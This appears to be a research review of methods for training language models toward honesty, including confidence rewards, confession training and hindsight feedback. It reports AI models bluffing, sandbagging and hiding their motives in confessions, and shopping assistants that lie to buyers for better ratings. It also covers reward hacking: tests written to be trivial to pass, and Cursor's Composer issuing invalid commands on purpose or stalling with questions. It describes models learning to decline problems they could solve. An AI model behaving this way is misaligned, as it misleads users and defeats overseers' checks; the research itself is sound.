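Only the first term depends on the confidence the model reports, and it is smallest when q equals c. A model that is 60% sure loses 0.24 points on average if it reports 60%, and 0.40 if it reports 100%.

Used alone, the Brier score lets a model give an answer it knows is wrong, say it is 0% sure, and lose nothing. Damani and colleagues instead subtract the Brier score from an ordinary reward for correctness. If a correct answer earns one point, the average reward is c² − (q − c)², where c is the chance that the answer is correct and q is the model's stated confidence. The model then does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be correct and stating its true confidence in it.

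A reward like this needs an answer key, so it suits trivia and mathematics better than advice about a marriage. Precise probabilities can also sound absurd in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

### What the reward does in training

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on factual questions with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a mistake. This is Kalai's rule with t at 0.5, although they didn't state the threshold in the questions. For comparison, they trained the same models with a right-or-wrong reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

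Both versions used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only mistakes and admissions of ignorance, the right-or-wrong reward scores them all the same, so the model doesn't learn to prefer the admissions. With the three-way reward, the admissions score above average. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer scores highest, so the model learns to answer questions it can get right.

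The table gives the average percentage of right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, in that order, over four sets of questions.

| Model | Given relevant documents? | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |
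| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |

Models trained with the right-or-wrong reward almost stopped saying "I don't know". The three-way reward cut mistakes by well over half in every case, but it produced 6 to 10 percentage points fewer correct answers than the right-or-wrong reward. For each correct answer lost, the models made roughly three to eight fewer mistakes. That trade is good if a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, but poor for a user who can easily check answers and wants as many leads as possible.

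The three-way reward also worked better than teaching models to imitate doubt. One alternative samples 256 answers to each training question, sets the target answer to "I don't know" if all of them are wrong, and fine-tunes the model on these targets. This made Qwen more cautious but not much better at identifying which questions it could answer. Without documents, it made mistakes on 11% of questions, slightly fewer than with the three-way reward, but answered only 10% correctly, compared with 19% with the reward.

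### How large the payment should be

The size of the reward for candour also matters. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that inspects a short Python program and calls it correct or buggy. If the model says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm this. No test can fully confirm that a program is correct, so the model always gets the reward for saying "correct" without a check, even when the program is buggy.

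Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a confirmed bug, and p the model's success rate when it tries to demonstrate one. On a buggy program, bluffing with "correct" earns b, and an honest attempt to demonstrate the bug earns pr on average. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so a group containing both kinds of answer pushes the model towards honesty when pr is greater than b and towards bluffing when it is smaller. One of the coding models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before this training. At that rate, if "correct" earned 1 point, a confirmed bug would have to earn more than 1.36 points for training to favour honesty.

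Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two coding models, on logic puzzles with the same structure, and on school mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant cases. Results were mixed below 1 because p changes during training. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at them, but the more reliable reward for bluffing makes attempts rarer. If p rises fast enough, the expected reward for honest attempts overtakes the reward for bluffing before the attempts disappear.

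On the easier logic puzzles, all three runs at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed, and one of two runs at 0.93 survived. All four runs at 0.95 fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. To test whether honesty survived because the model got better at the puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but getting better no longer increased it. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with the checker survived.

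Models trained just above the threshold can also become less honest for a while. Early in training, the model is learning to call correct programs "correct", and the habit spreads to buggy ones. At a ratio of 1.25, the coding models' honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training stopped.

A much higher reward for correctly answering "buggy" causes the opposite error, because the model becomes more inclined to give that answer for all programs.

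| Coding model | Correct programs called correct before training | After training at pr/b = 2 | After training at pr/b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models caught around nine in ten buggy programs, so a developer who tested them only on buggy programs would have thought they worked well.

In the mathematics runs, which bear directly on Kalai's proposal, the guaranteed reward goes to "I don't know", and collapse means that the model claims ignorance about problems it could solve. Adding the penalty λ to every score does not change how the options compare, but it makes the rewards λ for declining, 1 + λ for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake. The condition pr > b then becomes p > λ/(1 + λ), and the right-hand side is Kalai's threshold t. A model whose overall success rate is below t may therefore learn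 to decline every problem.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 70% of the problems it attempted kept answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was about 3 (a confidence threshold of 0.75). When the penalty was about 9 (a threshold of 0.9), it stopped almost entirely in both runs. An ideal learner would have kept answering the problems it was more than 90% sure of. Early in training, a small model probably can't identify those problems well enough, so the penalties for hard problems also discourage it from answering easy ones.

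A developer can reduce this risk by starting with a generous reward. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model on harder logic puzzles, rewarding only answers the checker could confirm. They then switched to a reward under which copies without this first stage had fallen to between 4% and 15% honest. The model that had gone through the first stage stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

On the easier puzzles, a probe fitted to the model's activations before training could still tell the two kinds apart after the model had collapsed to giving nearly all of them the same verdict. The false verdicts were therefore deception as defined earlier, because they contradicted the model's own information. All these models had under four billion parameters, and most of the thresholds rest on one or two runs, so the exact ratios may not carry over to a commercial assistant. A developer would have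 to measure p on the model being trained and check for errors in both directions.

### Confessions

A model can also admit faults after answering. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking learned to write a confession as a second output when prompted by a system message. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including implied ones, assesses whether the answer followed them, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

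A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, confession training took up 25% of the run and used different examples from those in ordinary task training.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it had tried to alternate the lengths but failed.

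Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that even when a model has fooled the grader of its answer, telling the truth to the grader of its confession is usually easier than fooling that one too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on the task. But once the model has cheated, it can point to the trick in its confession, and a grader can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for problems. If a false confession succeeds half the time and an honest one succeeds more often, confessing honestly earns more reward.

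The researchers tested this on the word-count task, using the same weak grader to score both answers and confessions. As training went on, the model got better at tricking the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more honest, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

OpenAI also tested the model on tasks designed to make it scheme, cheat on tests, break instructions or hallucinate. On average, the probability that the model misbehaved and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all answers, not just the bad ones, so the share of faults it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about one in eighteen if the model misbehaved in 80% of cases, and more than one in five if it misbehaved in 20%.

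The kind of fault makes a difference:

- Deliberate shortcuts are the easiest to confess, because the model can show what it did.
- Honest mistakes account for almost all the missed confessions. The model had misread an ambiguous instruction or didn't realise that it had gone wrong.
- Results for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, seemed to get worse in a later training run. Barak and colleagues found that the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%.

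In the sandbagging cases, the model confessed what it did but not why. A motive leaves less evidence than an action, which a grader can check against the answer, so the argument that telling the truth is easier than lying may be weaker for motives. OpenAI's examples don't include flattery. A model might readily confess to ignoring a word limit but not recognise that its praise for a business plan was excessive.

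Barak and colleagues compared the model before and after training. They found little change in cases where it had behaved well, since it rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. Where it had misbehaved, it became more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction, rather than that it wasn't sure.

The main limitation of confessions is that they reveal a fault without preventing it. An assistant that falsely told a user a ticket was booked, as in the booking experiment, could confess to the developer while the user still believed the booking was real. Users would benefit only if the product showed them the confession, or if the developer used it to block or correct the answer. OpenAI presents the method mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis.

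Penalising the faults that confessions reveal could destroy the incentive to confess. If an honest confession earns 0.5 points and the developer deducts 1 point for every fault confessed, a model that has cheated scores higher by keeping quiet. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that such training would favour models that hide their bad behaviour along with models that behave well. Developers might more safely look for patterns in the confessions and repair the graders that the model has learned to trick.

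*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises another concern about confession training, which adjusts the same parameters that produce the main answer and so could in theory make the model worse at its tasks. The paper proposes training honesty into an adapter, a small add-on set of parameters that is switched off while the model writes its answer. Because the adapter can't affect the answer, this removes the risk, but it also removes any chance that practice in confessing would make the answers more honest.

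Unlike penalties, confessions also don't require a grader that knows in advance whether an answer broke a rule. Developers can therefore train models to confess using ordinary tasks instead of specially built tests.

### How often leading models guess

The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that shows how much progress current models have made. Its main score gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a mistake and 0 for declining to answer, the same values as in TruthRL (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of mistakes among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a model that always guesses would have a rate of 100%.

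| Model | Published | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Maximum | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Maximum | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | – | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Maximum | 55% |

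The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which reported that GPT-6 Astra improved without losing accuracy. The October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in October while guessing on only about one in nine of the questions it couldn't answer, so a capable model doesn't have to guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate suggests that a new version won't necessarily improve on the last. We can't tell from these figures which training rewards the companies used.

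A low rate can also mislead. In September the lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can reach such a figure by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly. The rate also doesn't measure how many questions a model can answer correctly. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on half of the other 40, while another gets 30 right and guesses wrongly on 30% of the other 70. The second has the lower rate, but it makes 21 mistakes to the first model's 20 and gives half as many correct answers.

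The main score also has a weakness, because a model can guess often and still score well when the penalty for a wrong answer is only 1. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and a main score of 43, which implies that it got about 24% of questions wrong and declined only about 9%. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would have scored −5, worse than declining every question, though the model might have answered fewer questions if it had been told about the harsher penalty.

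Artificial Analysis now penalizes wrong guesses in its overall Intelligence Index, which partly meets Kalai and colleagues' demand for changes to mainstream rankings. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination 5%. Even that 5% can discourage guessing. For a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, a simple weighted sum would add 0.036 points to the index if one refusal became a correct answer and subtract 0.125 if it became a mistake. Another guess would therefore raise the model's expected score only if it were more than about 78% sure. On HLE-Diamond, a set of hard questions that makes up another 10% of the index, a wrong answer is still penalized no more than an admission of ignorance.

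### Whether users accept doubt

Rewards for candour could conflict with user signals if people dislike hearing "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and argues that reward models inherit this preference. Because that evidence concerns annotators, it doesn't establish how people respond when they rely on an assistant for their own affairs, or whether they return to one that admits ignorance. The earlier experiments on flattery don't establish this either, since an assistant can disagree confidently or agree hesitantly.

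Even a modest dislike of doubt among users would weaken the scoring rule. Suppose 70% of users would click thumbs-up on a confident answer, right or wrong, because they can't tell the difference, but only 30% would for "I don't know". If the developer adds predicted thumbs-up to the reward with a weight of 1, answering earns an extra 0.4 points relative to declining. With a penalty of 3 for mistakes, the model would then answer whenever it was more than 65% sure, instead of 75%. With a penalty of 1, the threshold would drop from 50% to 30%. To restore the 75% threshold, the developer would have to know the size of the users' bias and raise the penalty from 3 to 4.6.

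How the assistant expresses doubt probably matters a good deal. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can also hedge, leave out dubious details or ask a question. If asked for Kalai's birthday, it could say "sometime in autumn", which is true and may be all the user needs. A developer could A/B test several of these responses against a bare "I don't know" on questions with known answers, and record the ratings and how often users went on to rely on something false.

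## Collecting feedback after the outcome is known

When a user asks an assistant which laptop to buy and clicks thumbs-up at the end of the chat, they haven't bought the laptop yet. Their rating reflects how well they expect it to work, and much of that expectation came from the assistant. The assistant can therefore earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by making the user more hopeful about bad advice, and training on such ratings reinforces both.

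Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating after the rater has seen what the advice led to. With this hindsight feedback, a rater who was sold a laptop can notice that it is too slow without having to spot the false sentence in the sales pitch. Waiting for real consequences takes time, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical, so in Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) a language model simulates the consequences and the rater sees the result. An earlier version of *RLHS* attributes the benefit to the delay itself, so a company could also ask its users for ratings later.

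### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let s be the state of the world after the chat, including facts the user doesn't know, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Let z be the user's state of mind, and let EU(s, z) be the benefit that a user with that state of mind can expect from acting in that world. Liang and colleagues define two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s given z)

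hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s given w).

Here b is the user's belief about the world, P is the simulator's, and w is the information the simulator has. In both formulas, b affects what the user does, since someone who thinks a television has 8K may buy it. In the foresight value, b also determines which world the user imagines, so the assistant's words change both the purchase and its expected result. A developer can keep the conversation out of w by leaving it out of the simulator's prompt. The assistant can then influence what the user buys, but not how the simulated purchase turns out.

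This is why even an inaccurate simulation can help. Suppose a buyer needs a television with 8K, and the assistant falsely says that a particular set has it. The buyer becomes 95% sure of this and buys the set. A set that meets the buyer's need scores 1, and one that doesn't scores −1. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and a more emphatic lie that made the buyer 99% sure would raise it to 0.98. A simulator that gets a television's resolution wrong 30% of the time would value this purchase at 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, however emphatic the lie was. It would value the purchase of a set that really has 8K at 0.4 on average, so honest advice still earns more.

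Independence stops the assistant from creating errors in the simulation, but training can still exploit errors that are already there. If the simulator were wrong about a certain brand 60% of the time, the two values would change sign for that brand, and bad advice would earn more reward than good advice.

The simulation must also run far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping it after N steps misstates the difference in benefit between two assistants by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards per step, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and the range is 1, the maximum error is 9 with no simulated steps, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The results of a career choice could take far longer to appear than those of a purchase, which may be clear within the first few steps.

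### The shopping experiment

Each scenario offered three products from one of ten categories, such as televisions or refrigerators. A product had a price and eight features, each of them present, absent or unspecified. The assistant saw the full table. The buyer saw at most the prices and had one absolute requirement. Llama-3.1-70B played the buyer, the rater and the simulator, and the assistants in training were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One comparison went as follows:

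1. The buyer talks to the assistants of two shops that offer the same three products.
2. After each conversation, the buyer picks a product or leaves without buying.
3. The simulator works out the result. With "partial hindsight" the buyer learns whether the chosen product meets the requirement, and with "oracle hindsight" the buyer gets the full information.
4. The rater says which shop gave better service, in light of both the conversations and the results.
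5. Training makes the preferred kind of conversation more likely.

For ordinary RLHF, the researchers collected the ratings without revealing any outcomes. The tasks were shopping, choosing a restaurant, and choosing an online course. They gathered 11,000 comparisons for each task, including 1,000 for validation, and kept 1,200 further scenarios for testing. They trained some models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and others with DPO, which adjusts the language model directly to fit the comparisons.

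To check whether buyers were better off, Liang and colleagues calculated a "true utility" that played no part in training. A purchase that fails the requirement scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A purchase that meets the requirement scores the lowest price at which the buyer could have met it, divided by the price paid. For a buyer who needs 8K, three televisions might score like this:

| Choice | Has 8K? | True utility |
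|---|---|---|
| $500 television | No | −1 |
| $800 television | Yes | 800 / 800 = 1 |
| $1,000 television | Yes | 800 / 1,000 = 0.8 |
| Nothing | – | 0 |

An assistant that falsely claims the $500 set has 8K appears to save the buyer $300, so it may well get the higher immediate rating, but the purchase scores −1. Partial hindsight exposes that lie. It doesn't expose an assistant that hides the $800 set and sells the $1,000 one, because the buyer learns only that the purchased set has 8K. The measure is also crude because it scores a wasted $500 and a wasted $1,000 the same.

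### Satisfaction against utility

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. Both rose during training on hindsight ratings. The table gives Llama-2-7B's final results in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
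| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated buyers bought a product that lacked the one feature they needed, while giving the assistant nearly perfect ratings. The hindsight models did far better, but their average of 0.18 could still include many bad purchases. The best possible average is below 1 because in some scenarios no product qualifies. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses.

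*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much of the same team, examined how the models trained on immediate ratings misled buyers. When the cheapest product lacked the desired feature, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% after. When the table didn't specify the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's internal estimates of what was true had not worsened to the same degree, so many of these claims were deception in the strict sense.

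True but misleading statements also became more harmful. Before training, such a statement was associated with a loss of 0.49 points of utility. After training, the loss was 0.89 points, more than for any other tactic the team measured. A grader that checks one sentence at a time can't catch such statements, but hindsight feedback can, because the buyer ends up with the wrong product even if every sentence was true.

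### Human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States and gave each a shopping task with a set requirement. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used a version trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about the feature or the price, received replies that the model had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

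| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (chose to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to a company. The simulated raters had scored hindsight-trained models well below the other models, but real people rated the two almost equally before learning the outcome. With about 100 people per model, the study could have missed a real difference of up to roughly a third of a point. Still, in this task honesty lowered ratings little at first and raised them by more than a point after people learned the outcome. The first ratings were also more informative for the hindsight-trained model, where they correlated with true utility, than for the other model, where they showed no significant correlation.

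The participants didn't spend their own money and had no stake in whether the requirement was met. They used only the two trained versions, so the study doesn't measure how much either one had changed from the original model.

### Transfer to other tests

The team also tested the shopping-trained models, without further training, on standard measures of truthfulness. Higher scores are better in the first three rows, and lower scores are better in the last.

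| Test | Llama-3-8B before training | Immediate ratings | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, average over hallucination tasks | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, text summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, how far answers shift with the user's preferences | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

Hindsight training on shopping scenarios, such as selling televisions, also raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This transfer is encouraging, but the gain on sycophancy was small. Shopping scenarios reward accurate statements about products and give a model little practice in telling people unwelcome things about themselves.

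### Outcomes that users never discover

Feedback collected after the outcome helps only if the outcome reveals the assistant's fault. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a buyer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The table listed two, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only the $950 model qualified, and the buyer bought it. The researchers describe this as withholding information, but the statement was also false, and the assistant had the correct information. The purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, and the buyer has no reason to complain under partial hindsight.

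Real users often know even less than this buyer. Suppose that on a five-point scale users rate an honest answer 3.7, and rate a flattering falsehood 4.9 if they never find out it is false and 1 if they do. The falsehood's average rating is then 4.9 − 3.9d, where d is the share of users who find out, so delayed ratings favour honesty only if d is above about 31%. For a missing plane ticket, d is close to 100%. For a conspiracy theory it may be close to zero, and the Claude users who had come to believe one mostly expressed no regret. When few users would find out, a simulation has an advantage over waiting because it can show the rater facts that the user would never have come across.

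A simulator can't supply an outcome that nobody can define. A shopper can check whether a television has 8K, but someone who leaves a partner on an assistant's advice never learns how staying would have gone. If a simulator supplied that outcome, the feedback would depend on the simulator's own assessment of the relationship. Raters also still read the conversation, so an assistant's charm can raise its ratings even when they no longer have to predict the outcome.

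Luck adds noise as well. If one investment tip works out 90% of the time and another 80%, a rater who sees one result from each will see the better tip come out ahead 18% of the time, the worse one 8% of the time, and no difference 74% of the time. Training can average out this noise over many comparisons, which are easy to collect with simulated buyers but take much longer with real ones.

In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the simulated raters' judgments resembled theirs. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the majority's preferred shop in all ten and matched people's purchasing decisions 95% of the time. But if the true rate of agreement were 74%, ten out of ten would happen about one time in twenty, and a majority vote doesn't show how much individuals differ. The assistants were also small models from 2023 and 2024. A stronger model might simulate consequences more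 accurately, but it might also be better at finding cases where the simulation is wrong.

### A simulator with the assistant's blind spots

The simplest option for a developer is to use one model as both assistant and simulator. In the shopping task, this lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the assistant's worst faults there were lies about facts in its table. If a model has mistakenly learned that two medicines are safe together, a simulator built from the same model will probably report that the patient is fine. Training would then reinforce an honest mistake, as the Bayesian Truth Serum reward would.

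Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, use a more ambitious simulation, in which a model lists events that could follow from a piece of advice over days, months and years, identifies the groups of people affected and describes their concerns. The assistant uses this information to revise its answer and is then trained to prefer the revised version. With GPT-4o-mini as both adviser and simulator, the revised answers beat those of three other methods in 99% of comparisons on one safety benchmark, but in only 50–55% on another, where they lost about 40%.

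Sun and colleagues point out that the simulator doesn't need to share human values, because it only predicts events. But their simulator takes the assistant's answer as input, while RLHS can leave the answer out of the prediction. An answer that makes a risky plan sound safe could therefore make the forecast more optimistic. The tests measured safety and don't show whether the predicted events would have happened.

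*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) gives reason for caution about inaccurate simulations. It cites findings that models choose better actions when they know each option's true outcome, but that noisy predictions can make their choices worse. That work concerns models choosing what to do next, where a wrong prediction leads directly to a wrong action. Random errors matter less in training, as with a grader's false alarms.

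### An argument against rewarding outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *MONA*, recommend nearly the opposite of waiting for the outcome when training future AI systems whose plans people can't follow. A model rewarded for observed outcomes may learn to tamper with whatever measures them. In one of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. Their method instead rewards each step immediately, based on an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be, and never uses the actual result.

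That forecast is a foresight value, so it has the weakness that RLHS is meant to remove. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the model an incentive to make the overseer too hopeful, and that it doesn't solve sycophancy. RLHS protects against an assistant swaying the forecast by what it says, while their method protects against it swaying the outcome, or the user's view of it, by what it does afterwards.

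The shopping assistants had no contact with buyers after the sale. A companion app that talks to someone every day could spend a week reassuring them about a bad decision before the follow-up question. It could also steer people towards modest choices that rarely disappoint. Simulating the outcome as soon as the chat ends would prevent the reassurance but not the excessive caution.

### Asking real users later

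*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test with real users, a two-week trial of a browser extension called BITE with eight people. When someone finished a chat with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on a topic such as travel or homework, the extension asked for a rating. If they later opened a Gmail message that closely resembled the chat, such as a booking confirmation, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked for a new rating.

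The extension captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their trust rating 40 times, lowering it in 32 cases, and their accuracy rating 23 times, lowering it in 20. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it.

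The direction of the results fits the argument for hindsight, but the evidence is thin. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and testing five qualities gives about a 23% chance of at least one such result by luck alone. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations. An email is a weak sign that an outcome has occurred. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also can't separate better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that a result was obvious. The extension has to read people's chats and email. It kept browsing records on the user's computer and asked permission before sharing each stretch, yet three of the eight participants wanted finer control.

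*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a shorter kind of hindsight by training on the user's next message. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets an essay and complains, the method compares how likely the model was to write each word of the essay before and after reading the complaint. Words that become less likely count as mistakes. This needs no rating, but it picks up only faults that the user notices during the chat. If a user writes "thank you" for a false answer, training would reinforce that answer.

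*ReLiveGym* (2026) instead replays weeks of real events to AI agents, which make commitments each day and later see what happened. In one version, each day's reading includes a record of the agent's past commitments and their results, such as the number of false alarms. Real outcomes replace the simulator's guesses, but the agent learns from this record rather than through a training reward.

Among deployed products, the coding tool Cursor comes closest to training on outcomes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards for its Composer model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether users keep an edit is better evidence of its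 value than a click, because they have usually run the code by then, but an edit with a hidden security flaw would also stay in the code.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers fixed that by changing the reward for edits. An adviser trained on outcomes might similarly learn to avoid giving any advice that could turn out badly.

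Most of Cursor's feedback arrives within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring fewer but clearer signals, because users will be judging finished work. Outside coding, a later survey may not ask about outcomes. For example, according to Moveworks' *Customer Satisfaction Survey (CSAT)*, the workplace assistant asks people who used it in the previous eight days for an overall star rating, not whether a particular piece of advice worked.

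*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) finds that the main training methods still depend heavily on immediate judgements of single responses. *Position* (2026) notes that these judgements are cheap to collect and easy to optimise. A developer could keep most of these advantages by collecting delayed judgements for a small sample of conversations and using them to find where the immediate ones mislead.

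## Measuring long-run benefit to the user

A follow-up question about a laptop or a booking covers only one piece of advice, but some effects of an assistant build up over months and can't be traced to a single answer. A user may lose the habit of working things out alone, see friends less, or become much better at their job. To capture these effects, a developer has to decide which changes count as benefit and then measure what happens to the person.

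### Seven candidate measures

Suppose someone uses an assistant for six months while retraining as an accountant. A developer could measure whether the assistant helped in at least seven ways, but it could score well on any of them without having helped.

| Measure | What the developer asks or records | How an unhelpful assistant could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Does the person still use the assistant? | The person uses it out of habit or can't manage without it |
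| Delayed satisfaction | Looking back, does the person think the advice was good? | The person never learned that some of it was wrong |
| Progress towards goals | Has the person reached the goal? | The assistant talked the person into an easier goal |
| Regret | Would the person make the same choices again? | The assistant advised against anything risky |
| Accuracy of beliefs | Does the person know the tax rules and their own job prospects? | The questions cover facts that don't affect the person's choices |
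| Independent skill | Can the person prepare accounts alone? | The person only wanted finished accounts and lost time practising |
| Well-being | How does the person score on a standard questionnaire about mood or life satisfaction? | The assistant hid bad news |

Retention is the only one of these measures that includes no information about the person's life. It counts visits over months, so it is engagement over a longer period. It is somewhat better evidence of benefit than a click, because most people eventually drop a useless tool. But it counts a trainee who passes the exams and cancels the subscription as a loss, and one who keeps failing and asking for help as a success. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but also that the company tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns because they show that ChatGPT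 is useful.

Accuracy of beliefs is the closest of the seven to honesty. Rewarding well-being can encourage dishonesty. If someone asks whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved a parent who has died, a false "no" may spare them much grief, which would count as a gain on a well-being questionnaire. Many people would, on reflection, object to being deceived, but they can't object to a lie they haven't discovered. A developer who rewarded well-being would therefore still need a separate penalty for deception.

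### Trials in which use, liking and benefit came apart

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed serious advice about as readily as trivial advice, and more than 60% took the suggested step even when it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

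Their well-being was no better than the control group's. It was slightly lower right after the conversation, and by the follow-up the difference had shrunk to −0.02 on the researchers' combined score (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Because the control group also talked to a chatbot and got some advice from it, the trial can't show whether people would have done better or worse without a chatbot. It also covers only a single conversation.

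The trial shows that user surveys without a control group can mislead any company about whether its advice works. On a five-point scale, people who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who hadn't, and their well-being had also improved more. But the control group, which received advice about hobbies, showed the same pattern, perhaps because people who are ready to change something tend to improve anyway.

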